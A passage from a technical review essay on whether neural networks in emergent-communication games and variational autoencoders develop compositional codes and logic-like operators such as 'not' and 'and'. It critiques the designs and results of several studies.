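which is the average of the two messages. Adding a fixed vector to the rule does not help, since the same requirement leads back to the average. But "x or x" also means x, so the same argument makes "or" the average too, and the two operators become identical. Negation makes the clash worse. The average of x and 2c − x is c, whatever x is. As "x and not x" the vector c would have to denote nothing at all, and as "x or not x" it would have to denote everything.

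This argument assumes that messages with the same meaning are the same vector. In practice, the decoder only has to interpret the result correctly, and many different vectors may produce the same decisions. Suppose messages are the lists of 0s and 1s used earlier to represent sets, and the decoder accepts any object whose number is above one half. If M multiplies every number by 0.4, an object in both sets gets 0.8 and an object in only one gets 0.4, so the decoder accepts only the overlap and the rule works as "and". The message for "red and red" then has 0.8 where "red" has 1, but the decoder accepts the same objects for both. If M instead leaves the numbers unchanged, every object in either set gets at least 1, so the rule works as "or".

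The trick fails once operators are nested. In "(x and y) and z", an object in x and z but not in y gets 0.4 from the inner "and", then 0.4 × (0.4 + 1) = 0.56, so the decoder wrongly accepts it. Multiplying by one third instead of 0.4 fixes this case but breaks "(x and y) and (z and w)", where an object in all four sets gets only 4/9, so the decoder wrongly rejects it. A linear "and" can therefore do well when used once, as it did for Andreas and Klein, but still be unsuitable for building larger expressions. They concluded that "and" and "or" have some counterpart in the messages, but that a linear map does not approximate it well everywhere.

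### Learning to combine symbols

The same question takes a different form when messages are made of symbols, because there is no obvious way to add or reflect symbols. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) trained a teacher network and a student network to communicate about sets of images. The teacher sees ten targets that fit a concept and ten distractors that do not, then sends a message of up to five symbols. The student uses the message to sort a set of images into targets and distractors. The two networks see the same images in one game but different examples of the same concept in the other, where describing individual images doesn't help the student.

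The concepts were built from five shapes and six colours. Each was a single shape or colour, or two of them joined by "and" or "or", and any part could be negated, as in "red and not triangle". Mu and Goodman removed formulas that were always true or never true, which left 312 concepts. On concepts missing from training, students judged 87 percent of images correctly in the same-images game and 75 percent in the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

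To look for operators, Mu and Goodman trained new networks on every concept and then trained a set of small transformers on the teacher's messages. One transformer for each colour and shape learned to imitate the teacher's messages for it. Three more learned to turn those messages into messages for "not", "and" and "or". The "and" model, for example, received messages for "yellow" and "triangle" and had to produce the teacher's message for "yellow and triangle". The researchers kept some conjunctions and disjunctions out of this training, had the models compose messages for them, and gave the results to the student:

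| Message given to the student | Same images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's real message | 86% | 84% |
| Message from the composition models | 65% | 70% |
| Real message for the nearest other formula | 56% | 56% |
| Random real message | 50% | 50% |

The composition models could memorize almost any code, but memorizing would not help with new combinations, so their lead over the last two rows is evidence that the code has some regularity. Their gain over the 50 percent baseline was about two fifths of the real messages' gain in the first game and three fifths in the second.

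It is harder to tell how much of that regularity represents "and". For "green and triangle", a third of the distractors are green things that are not triangles, a third are triangles that are not green, and a third are neither. A student that received only "green" and interpreted it perfectly would accept all ten targets and wrongly accept a third of the distractors, scoring 83 percent. Mu and Goodman found that networks often got stuck at about this score in training by using colour and ignoring shape. They had to add random exploration to the teacher's choice of symbols to improve on it. Messages that imperfectly convey only half of the formula could therefore produce a score of 65 to 70 percent. The nearest-formula comparison does not rule this out, because the formula closest to "green and triangle" may be something like "green and square", which excludes every target. Comparison with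 the message for "green" alone would have been a stricter test.

The messages themselves give mixed evidence of conjunction. One teacher's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from its message for "green" and none from its message for "triangle".

Mu and Goodman did not test whether their "not" model could handle new content, because there were too few negated colours and shapes to learn from. Even when they trained the model on the formulas themselves, a perfectly regular language, it memorized its ten examples and failed on the eleventh. The 65 to 70 percent therefore measures "and" and "or" but not a general "not".

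### When "and" comes for free

We may learn little about the receiver even from a code that fits "and" perfectly. In *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, the linguist Steinert-Threlkeld proved that every successful code can be described as an "and" of its symbols when three common conditions hold: the networks communicate about a fixed set of states, the receiver always identifies the right one, and every message has the same length.

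The proof considers, for each position in a message, the set of states whose messages have that symbol in that position. The true state belongs to all of these sets. Any second state in all of them would have the same message, so the receiver could not tell the two apart. The sets therefore overlap in exactly one state. In the repeat-or-switch code for the four coloured shapes, for example, an "a" in first place covers the red circle and the red square, an "a" in second place covers the red circle and the blue square, and the two sets share only the red circle. The description works even though the second letter doesn't stand for anything a person would call a concept, and it would work equally well for a code assigned at random.

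*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a way to test whether a receiver has learned the meanings of individual words. Signalling games are simple models, often without any neural network, in which senders and receivers learn meanings from rewards. In one game, two senders describe a professor's clothes, one with "dress" or "suit" and the other with "red" or "blue". Once the receiver has learned every pair, the second sender replaces "red" with an unknown word, "rouge". A receiver that had learned "dress" separately could still infer from "dress, rouge" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver gets no information from the message, because it has learned a response to each pair as a whole. It loses an average of one bit of information per message, when it should lose only half a bit from the loss of one word.

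Freeborn's remedy is a receiver that learns about each word separately and adds up the support for each answer. With "red" and "dress", the red dress gets support from both words, while the blue dress and the red suit each get support from one. Choosing in proportion to support would be right only half the time, so Freeborn adds a function that strongly favours the best-supported answer. The receiver then loses half a bit, as it should. In the linear example, too, addition produced "and" only because a threshold followed it. Freeborn points out that the resulting receiver is a very simple neural network.

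Steinert-Threlkeld dropped the fixed set of states to allow for words that do more than "and". In his game the objects change from round to round, and the target is always the largest, smallest, lightest or darkest one present. A message has two parts, so one could name the property and the other could act like "most" or "least". The effect of "least" depends on the property, so it does not pick out a set by itself. Neural networks with an ordinary receiver reached 98.5 percent success with two properties but did not give the two parts these separate roles. Networks whose receiver used the first symbol to choose a property to look at, and the second to choose an object, did develop separate symbols for property and direction. But that design already lets one symbol act on another, so the networks only had to learn which symbols to use in each role.

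### Games built around "not"

Steinert-Threlkeld had studied negation directly in an earlier paper, *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World*, and again in his dissertation. His motivating example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that wanted to signal "no leopard" could use a new call, or it could add a general "no" to the leopard call.

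In the negation game of Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), published in *Communication and Computation*, every state has an opposite, and there are half as many ordinary signals as states. The sender can put a special signal before an ordinary one, and the receiver then does the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. The players keep a tally of which choices have earned rewards and repeat those choices more often, so they are not neural networks.

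After 10,000 rounds, players with "not" did worse in small worlds than players with a separate word for each state, but better in large ones. With 4 states, players with "not" succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the others. With 16 states, they succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent. This suggests a reason "not" might be useful, but the players did not invent it.

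In a second version, the functional negation game, the receiver can ignore the special signal, treat it as an ordinary word, or take it to mean "do the opposite". Steinert-Threlkeld proved that in one form of this game the receiver always ends up choosing "do the opposite". In simulations of that form, the probability of this choice was at least 0.99 after 1,000 rounds. In a harder form, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.92.

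Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, removed more of the built-in agreement and also used neural networks as players. In their learned negation game, the players have to agree on which symbol means "not". In their combined game, they must also choose its effect from the same three readings. The four games leave different things to learning:

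| Game | Supplied by the designer | Left to the players |
|---|---|---|
| Negation game | Opposites, the symbol for "not" and its effect | Ordinary words |
| Functional game | Opposites, the symbol, a list of three effects, ordinary words for half the states | Which effect to choose and when to use the symbol |
| Learned game | Opposites and the effect of "not" | Which symbol means "not", ordinary words |
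| Combined game | Opposites and a list of three effects | Which symbol, which effect, ordinary words |

Groups of two or five neural networks reached average peak success rates of 85 to 87 percent in the learned game with 8 states and about 76 percent with 16. Todd and colleagues calculate that players who never used "not" could succeed at most half the time, so these networks did use it. In the combined game, which was harder, pairs averaged 81 percent with 8 states and 67 percent with 16, but groups of five averaged only 64 and 57 percent.

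Those last two figures may not be evidence of negation. The players have nine symbols for 16 states, and one of the three readings treats the ninth as an ordinary word. If that lets them name nine of the 16 states, they could reach 56 percent without "not". With five symbols for 8 states, they could reach 63 percent. But at least one group of five learned negation in the 16-state game, since the best run peaked at 84 percent.

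In all four games, the program contains the list of opposites and looks up the answer whenever a player uses "not", so the networks never have to compute or represent a complement. These experiments show that learners can adopt a ready-made operator and agree on a symbol for it, but they are not evidence that a network develops such an operator in its own representations.

### Did the tasks supply the logic?

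The main objection to the positive results is that people built the logic into the training tasks. Andreas and Klein trained their network without words, but its training scenes and targets had the same form as those in the human data, and people describe those targets with phrases such as "all green objects that are not a triangle". Mu and Goodman generated every concept from a formula. They also matched the message format to the formulas, using 14 symbols to match the total number of shapes (5), colours (6) and operators (3), and a maximum length of five to match the longest formulas, which had the form "not x and not y".

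The objection is right that the conditions came from the task, which gave the networks a reason to represent them, as in Andreas's later experiment with handwritten digits. But a network can express many conditions without having an operator that relates them. Andreas and Klein describe this alternative, a network that would place each condition at an essentially random point among its possible messages. Such a network could play the game perfectly, but no simple map would turn each message into its negation.

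Mu and Goodman's results support this distinction. Their student scored 99.8 percent when it learned from the true formulas, so it could use a logical language. The networks had enough symbols for such a language, and their task consisted entirely of formulas, but they developed a less regular and less accurate code. A logical task does not guarantee logical messages, so the regular "not" in Andreas and Klein's network needs a further explanation.

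The decoder's design could be part of that explanation. Mu and Goodman's student turns the message into one vector and the image into another, and accepts the image if their dot product is positive. Reversing the sign of the message vector reverses the sign of every dot product, so the student accepts exactly the images it rejected before. This is true even with random weights, so a researcher who searched these vectors for a linear "not" would find a perfect one that came from the decoder's design and not from training.

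Andreas and Klein's decoder has additional layers, so it does not guarantee this symmetry, though it may come close. Their finding also shows more than symmetry in the decoder, because they fitted N to messages that the encoder produced for opposite conditions. The encoder could have put those messages anywhere the decoder would interpret them correctly, and it put them roughly opposite each other. But the encoder's input is symmetrical too, since replacing a set of targets with its complement only swaps the two labels on every object. An untrained encoder might preserve some of that symmetry, so the missing comparison with a random network matters.

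A better test of the objection would be to leave every negated condition out of training. If the fitted "not" then turned a message for "red" into one that the decoder read as "not red", the result could not have come directly from the task. Neither pair of researchers ran this experiment. For "and", the equivalent would be to train only on single attributes and their negations.

### Nested operators

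The early studies all used expressions with very little nesting. Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several transformations are applied in sequence. Mu and Goodman's most complex concepts had the form "not x and not y", and they suggested "green or (blue and triangle)" as a challenge for later work. Steinert-Threlkeld's players could not send a double negation, so his game did not require two negations to cancel out.

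*Using Logic to Evolve More Logic* (LaCroix, 2019) came closer with simple learners trained by reward. The operator "nand", which means "not both", can be built from two simpler ones. If the first input is false, the answer is always true, and if the first input is true, the answer is the negation of the second. Learners that acquired the simpler operators while learning to combine them had an overall success rate above 95 percent in 88 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent of runs for learners that started from scratch. Every other logical operator can be built from "nand", but LaCroix only outlined how to continue to three inputs. The rewards also came directly from each operator's truth table.

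More recent work has mostly studied other questions. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), four networks that each saw part of a sequence of images developed messages with a separate position for each property in all 80 runs, and reached 98.3 percent accuracy on held-out cases. Such a code lists attributes, so the only operator it needs is "and", which the listing already implies. The players in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics* (2026) do use "and" and "or", but they start with a shared language that already contains these words and the rules for interpreting them.

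*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests nested logic. One model receives a formula with two to five levels of nesting and describes it as an everyday situation without using logical words. Another model then has to recover an equivalent formula. However, all 14 models tested are language models, so they had learned from text full of "not", "and" and "or". No published study appears to have run a comparable test on networks that invented their own messages.

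The maps that Andreas and Klein fitted would be enough for a first attempt. "Red or circle" means the same as "not (not red and not circle)", so a researcher could apply N to two messages, combine them with the map for "and", apply N again, and see whether the decoder reads the result as "or". If N is a reflection through c, the algebra gives

Mx + My + (2c − 4Mc),

which is the "and" map plus a fixed vector. In the earlier example with M = 0.4 and a threshold of one half, the fixed vector adds 0.2 to every number. An object in neither set then gets 0.2, an object in one gets 0.6 and an object in both gets 1, so the decoder correctly reads the message as "or". Whether a trained decoder would do the same is still unknown.

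## What makes invented codes compositional?

Rewarding two networks for identifying the right object does not favor a compositional code, because any code with a different message for every object earns the same reward. Hardly any of these codes are compositional. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for counting them. Suppose objects have two attributes with eight values each, and a message is two letters from an alphabet of eight. A compositional code gives each attribute its own position (2 ways) and each value of an attribute its own letter (8! = 40,320 ways per attribute), which makes 2 × 40,320², or about 3.3 billion codes. But there are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, ways to give the 64 objects different messages. Training does not pick among these at random, but something besides the reward has to lead the networks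 to a compositional code.

### Perfect scores without a compositional code

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, demonstrated the problem with a game of questions and answers. One network sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each of which has four possible values. Another network cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. It asks two questions of one symbol each and gets a one-symbol answer to each. The networks trained on 80 percent of the 64 objects and reached a perfect score on them in all three versions of the game:

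| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a name for the whole object. Twelve answer symbols are exactly enough for one per attribute value, but the networks gave meaning only to pairs of answers. The questioner's first symbol determined which two attributes the answerer reported, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values.

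A compositional code appeared only in the last version. An answerer without memory cannot tell the first round from the second, so a symbol has to mean the same thing in both. The questioner came to use each of its symbols to ask for one attribute, and the answer "1" meant "blue" after the colour question and "triangle" after the shape question. Kottur and colleagues shrank the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

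### Small memories and short messages

In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) explain why limited memory should encourage compositional codes. With five colours and five shapes, a code that lists every object needs 25 entries, while a compositional code needs only 10. But the compositional code needs longer messages. Encoding colour and shape separately takes 3 bits each, or 6 in total, while numbering the 25 objects takes 5. Limiting the network's size should therefore favour the compositional code, while limiting messages to very few bits should favour the list.

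Their experiment used six attributes with ten values each, which make a million combinations. Giving each combination its own number takes 20 bits, while encoding each attribute separately takes 24. The smallest networks that could do the task succeeded only when messages were long enough to encode each attribute separately. Larger networks also succeeded with fewer than 24 bits, which requires a code that mixes attributes.

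Resnick and colleagues also expected networks above a certain size to memorize the training examples instead of finding their structure. This happened occasionally. One network with 971,400 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got every training example right and every new one wrong. But most large networks did not memorize, even with 1.5 million parameters. So although limited memory can force a network to develop a compositional code, networks with ample memory can develop one too.

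### Starting again with new learners

A listener that has played with the same speaker for a long time can handle any irregularity in the code. A new listener has to learn the code from examples, and it needs fewer of them if what it learns about "red" from circles also applies to squares. Li and Bowling (2019) tested this in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* with a perfectly regular code for 32 coloured shapes and 100 scrambled versions of it, and new listeners learned the regular code much faster. Chaabouni and colleagues found the same advantage for more compositional codes even when the new learners had a different architecture from the original networks.

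Li and Bowling then trained a speaker with 50 listeners in turn, each for 6,000 steps. The average topographic similarity of the speaker's code rose to 0.59. When the speaker kept the same listener throughout, the average fell to 0.51. They ran each version 1,000 times, so the difference is reliable, but it is small.

Ren and colleagues got a much larger effect by replacing the speaker as well. Their method, iterated learning, comes from research on how human languages evolve. In each generation, a new speaker trains briefly on its predecessor's messages, and a new listener learns from the new speaker. The two then play the game, and the speaker's messages become the training data for the next speaker.

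The brief training favours regular codes because a speaker learning an irregular code picks up regular patterns first. For a while, its own code is more regular than the one it is copying, but with more training it reproduces the irregularities too. Ren and colleagues therefore had to stop the training at the right time. Over the last ten of 80 generations, topographic similarity averaged 0.20 when each speaker trained on its predecessor's messages for 100 rounds, 0.94 for 2,000 rounds and 0.84 for 8,000. Playing the game also matters, because it eliminates the easily learned codes that give several objects the same message.

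Whether new learners make a code more compositional depends partly on how the input is represented. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), networks communicated how many objects of each of two kinds they had received. Compositional codes came to dominate when the input was a concatenated list or an image, but did not develop when it was in a format called a "bag".

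### Larger populations

A larger population might produce a more regular code, because a speaker with many listeners cannot rely on the peculiarities of one partner. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) found that larger populations developed more structured codes, with less variation between runs, when the networks learned at different speeds. Adding more networks of the same kind brought no consistent improvement. According to their review, *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) had reported slight gains from larger populations, but only in a few settings.

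A population of listeners can weaken the effect of new learners. When Li and Bowling used ten listeners and replaced them one at a time, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56, presumably because most listeners at any time had already learned the existing code. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59.

Training populations of networks makes it possible to study whether they come to share a code, which is a separate question from whether the code is compositional. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained ten networks to pick out photographs of faces using single symbols. When half of the networks always spoke and the other half always listened, two speakers used the same symbol for the same scene only 16 percent of the time, and the listeners learned each speaker's private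 code. When the networks took turns speaking and listening, and listeners also learned to imitate speakers, agreement was 74 percent. The success rate was 95 percent in both cases.

The shared symbols went with groups of attributes rather than single ones. One went with smiling, young and blond faces, and another with faces that were male, grey-haired and not young. Nothing required the networks to separate attributes that tend to occur together, and they could not combine symbols because each message contained only one.

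### Describing what several objects share

In the set games of Mu and Goodman, a message has to fit several objects at once, so naming just one of them helps little. *CtD*, short for "Composition through Decomposition", builds a two-step training method on this idea. The sender has a codebook of learned vectors that serve as its symbols. In the first step, it receives several images that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and averages their representations. Averaging keeps what the images have in common and weakens the rest, so the closest codebook vector can come to stand for "blue". In the second step, the sender combines several symbols to describe images such as a blue triangle.

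The table compares training with both steps, the second step alone and the first step alone. All tests used concept combinations missing from the second step's training data. The matching score pairs each symbol with one concept and measures how consistently the messages follow that pairing.

| Data | Accuracy, second step only | Accuracy, first step only | Accuracy, both steps | Matching score, second step only | Matching score, both steps |
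|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The QR codes encode five attributes as a pattern of black and white squares. Networks described them almost perfectly using symbols that hardly corresponded to concepts, so high accuracy again did not require a compositional code. Results were also weaker on photographs of everyday scenes.

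Compositionality depended on showing the sender several images at once. When the sender saw only one target image in the first step, accuracy on the attribute lists barely changed, but the measures of compositionality dropped almost to chance.

However, the researchers used concept labels to choose which images to show together. They also gave the sender exactly as many symbols as there were concepts and set the message length to the number of concepts in each description. The perfect scores show that networks can learn one symbol per concept and reuse those symbols in new combinations when someone presents the concepts one at a time, but not that the networks would have found the same concepts themselves.

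### Messages about elasticity and friction

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Tomek Kaszyński used a task that doesn't group the images by concept. The inputs are videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The ball's elasticity and friction each have five possible levels, and its colour, its starting position and the lighting vary independently. A sender network describes each ball in a two-slot message, with one of five symbols in each slot. A receiver network gets the messages for two balls and must judge which is more elastic and which has more friction.

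The senders receive video features from either DINOv2, a vision network trained on images, or V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. Neither network's weights change during the game. Three receivers learn at the same time, and Kaszyński replaces all of them every 40 passes through the training data, so the messages have to be easy for new receivers to learn.

With two senders, one for each ball, 43 of 80 runs (54 percent) produced a compositional code, which Kaszyński defined as a positional disentanglement above 0.4. In the other runs, both slots carried information about both properties. In another version, four senders each saw a quarter of a ball's video and sent two symbols, and all 80 runs produced a compositional code. These are the main comparisons with DINOv2 features:

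| Senders per ball | Slots per sender | Symbols per ball | Compositional runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with 25 possible symbols | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 43 of 80 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 of 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 20 of 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 80 of 80 |
| 4, with randomly chosen frames | 2 | 8 | 20 of 20 |

In the last row, the pattern held even with random frames, which rules out the simple explanation that the senders specialized because one saw only the slide and another only the bounce. Replacing the receivers also mattered, since without it only 20 percent of runs with one sender per ball produced a compositional code.

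Kaszyński concludes that the effect comes from having several separate senders and not from the number of symbols. The evidence for ruling out the number of symbols is incomplete, because the control did not match the message capacity of four senders as intended. It used four symbols per ball, which allow 625 messages, while four senders use eight, which allow 390,625. Doubling a single sender's symbols from two to four made compositional codes rarer, so extra symbols alone probably do not explain the result. A single sender with eight symbols would be a fairer comparison.

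The measure is also more lenient than the original posdis, because Kaszyński divides the gap in information by the information the slot carries about its best-matched property, not by the slot's total entropy. A slot that carries very little information, all of it about friction, scores close to 1 on this version and close to 0 on the original. The average of 0.999 with four senders therefore shows that slots did not mix the two properties, but it does not show that each slot described its property well.

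### Blanking one slot

A causal test gives stronger evidence. Kaszyński froze a sender that had developed a compositional code and trained a new receiver to answer a new question: is ball A's elasticity greater than ball B's friction? The receiver was right 93.8 percent of the time. Kaszyński then blanked one slot at a time:

| Blanked slot | Needed for the question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
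| Ball A, elasticity | Yes | 14.7 points |
| Ball A, friction | No | 0.4 points |
| Ball B, elasticity | No | 2.9 points |
| Ball B, friction | Yes | 15.2 points |

Losses of about 15 points are best judged against the accuracy possible from ball B's friction alone, rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing. With five equally common levels, a receiver given only that friction would be right 76 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how ties count. This is because almost any elasticity exceeds the lowest friction level and none exceeds the highest. Blanking ball A's elasticity slot reduced accuracy to about 79 percent, so the receiver seems to have lost nearly all its information about that ball's elasticity.

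Another result seems to conflict with this. A network trained to name a ball's elasticity level from a single message was right 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Kaszyński infers that the messages encode comparisons between balls instead of values. But each sender gets data about only one ball, so its message can't encode a comparison. If the message contained no information about that ball's elasticity, no receiver could use it to compare two balls. The low accuracy seems more likely to come from a problem with training the naming network.

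### What the design supplied

Kaszyński did not specify which slot the senders should use for which property, but the design made a compositional code easy to reach. Messages had as many slots as there were properties (two), and as many symbols were available as there were levels (five). The receiver had a separate output for each property, and training corrected the two outputs separately. A one-slot message could not count as compositional, so the 0 of 20 in the first row was inevitable.

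Of the 80 runs with one sender per ball, 37 failed to separate the properties, so the design did not guarantee the result. When Kaszyński added a third property, damping, and a third slot, all three slots mainly encoded damping, the easiest property to read from the features. The code for six properties of photographs, such as brightness and saturation, spread them across the slots.

Using several senders did not always produce a compositional code either. In videos of two identical-looking balls colliding, where relative mass can be worked out only from motion, four senders produced compositional codes in all 20 runs with V-JEPA 2 features and all 20 with standard DINOv2 features, but in only 13 of 20 with features from a larger DINOv2. Accuracy on new combinations was 87.4 percent with V-JEPA 2 and 77.7 percent with the standard DINOv2, so the features also limited what the networks could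 communicate.

The task also had a large influence. Kaszyński trained networks on photographs from 80 categories, with the receiver choosing the matching category from five. On 20 new categories, the networks were right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Comparing the images' DINOv2 features directly gave 50.2 percent, so the messages lost useful information that the features contained. Kaszyński attributes this to the networks memorizing a code for each category, much as the networks of Kottur and colleagues named whole objects. With the same features, networks that had to compare brightness and saturation reached 75.9 percent. But networks using a single undivided symbol reached 74.9 percent on that task, so dividing messages into slots contributed little to the higher score.

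### One symbol per attribute

The most regular of these codes have a symbol for each attribute value, such as "blue" or "low friction". They support claim (a), that a network encodes attributes separately. But these codes list attributes, which doesn't require any symbol to change the meaning of another.

The question symbols of Kottur and colleagues come closest to an exception. The colour question has the same effect whatever the object is, and it determines what the answer "1" means. But it selects an attribute of an object and cannot apply to another message the way "not" can apply to "red" or to "red and square".

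Some tasks would reward a richer code. *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) presents a benchmark in which messages have to convey how many objects an image contains. Some of the objects are arranged in rows and columns, so a symbol that worked like "times" would be useful. Pairs of people chose the right image out of four in 87 percent of test questions, and the best network did so in 72 percent. On questions with both a new kind of object and a new number, people scored 69 percent and that network scored 38.5 percent. Cooper and Cooper did not look for operators such as "times" in the networks' messages.

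The pressures that favour one symbol per attribute could also favour a symbol for "not". The coloured shapes in *CtD* involve 17 concepts. If senders also had to express the negation of each, a code with a separate symbol for each concept and each negation would need 34 symbols, while a code with "not" would need 18 and would be easier for a new listener to learn. But every description in *CtD* is a single concept or a conjunction, and Kaszyński's receivers only compare properties, so a symbol for "not" would have had no use.

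## Do autoencoders learn parts that can be recombined?

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. It has no communication partner, so any compositional structure in the vector would have to come from the images and the network's design. The rebuilding task does not require such structure. If one autoencoder encodes coloured discs with a number for colour and a number for size, another can use the sum and difference of those numbers and rebuild every image equally well, because its decoder can undo the mixing.

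### Paying for precision

The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each number in the vector, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The penalty measures how far this curve is from a standard one, with mean 0 and spread 1:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number that has the standard curve for every image adds no penalty but gives the decoder no information. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 adds a penalty of at least 1.8, so training narrows it only if the extra precision improves the rebuilt images enough to outweigh that penalty.

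The beta-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1. Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) write in *SCAN* that well-chosen values of β produce more disentangled representations. On some data, however, the stronger penalty makes the network discard important details that occupy few pixels.

The disentanglement is usually explained statistically. The penalty pushes the numbers towards independent bell curves, so if colour and size are also independent in the data, giving each its own number seems the natural solution.

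### What unlabelled images leave open

A theorem shows that independence cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose colour and size, z₁ and z₂, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u and v are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. Generating images from u and v can produce exactly the same images, equally often, as generating them from colour and size. A learning method that receives only the images therefore has no basis for preferring one pair to the other.

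Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. More data does not help distinguish the old factors from the new ones, because both are consistent with all of it.

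Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven data sets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The choice of variant explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no measure that could reliably identify the good runs without labels. Finding one autoencoder with a well-separated code therefore shows that such a code is possible, but not that training on images usually produces it.

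The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may therefore naturally converge on the true factors. But both the model and the data must have properties that favour that solution, and most later work has tried to specify those properties.

### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

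*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) reviews two ways around the theorem. One is to train on more than separate images, such as consecutive video frames, several views of the same scene, extra variables recorded with each image, or images from before and after someone changes a factor. The other is to restrict how the factors may affect the image.

Their own results follow the second approach. In the simplest case, each factor affects a separate set of pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets overlap as long as neither contains the other, which allows for shadows and for objects that partly hide each other. Under some further conditions, a model that satisfies the same condition must recover the true factors, even if they are statistically dependent. These two conditions fit separate objects better than the attributes of one object. Changing a disc's size affects the pixels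 at its edge, while changing its colour affects all its pixels, including those at the edge, so the second set contains the first.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that factors can be recovered from unlabelled data, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured, if three conditions hold. The first, which can apply to attributes, is that small changes in different factors move an image in perpendicular directions, where the image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. The second is that every combination of factor values is possible, and the third is a technical condition on how factors interact.

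Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why both main conditions are necessary. The ball's position can be described by its distances along the field's length and width, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition. But only the distances along the length and width can take every combination of values, because the ball can be farther from the centre towards a corner than towards a side.

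These results do not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns data about which nothing else is known. The question is now whether real images satisfy the new conditions. Even size and brightness change an image in only roughly perpendicular directions, because enlarging a white disc and brightening it both brighten the pixels at its edge. The new theorem also requires every combination to be possible, so it does not cover a collection with, say, no blue squares. Researchers have directly tested whether disentangled autoencoders can handle missing combinations in practice.

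The perpendicularity condition also helps explain why VAEs often separate factors. A VAE adds independent noise to each number, so the encoder can make one number more precise than another. Suppose colour affects the image strongly and size affects it weakly. If each factor has its own number, the network incurs the training penalty for high precision only on colour. If both numbers mix colour and size, an error in either one changes the colour, so both need high precision.

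A simple calculation shows the difference. Let s be the squared effect of a number on the image, relative to β. For small, perpendicular effects, the lowest cost of that number's noise and precision together is ½ ln(1 + s). If s is 99 for colour and 3 for size, separate numbers cost

½ ln 100 + ½ ln 4 ≈ 3.0.

In the mixed code with u and v, each number has an s of 51, the average of 99 and 3, and the total is ln 52, or about 3.95. The separate code has a lower total. But if colour and size had equal effects, both codes would have the same total, and the ambiguity in the theorem would return.

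Simon and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the noise in a beta-VAE's numbers be correlated while keeping the pressure towards independence. The average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of simple 3D scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on images of flat shapes. Four other scores also fell on both data sets, which supports the idea that uncorrelated noise matters, although the standard beta-VAE's scores varied widely over ten runs.

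An autoencoder trained only on images can learn to encode attributes separately, which is claim (a), but it does so unreliably and partly because of its design. None of these experiments tested for operators that act like "not" or "and". Researchers have obtained such operators by defining or training them.

### Operators trained from examples

The Symbol-Concept Association Network (SCAN) starts with a beta-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained without labels on views of a virtual room. Each view contained a hat, a suitcase or an ice lolly, and the object, wall and floor could each have any of 16 colours. A second network then learned what symbols mean from only ten images for each of 133 concepts.

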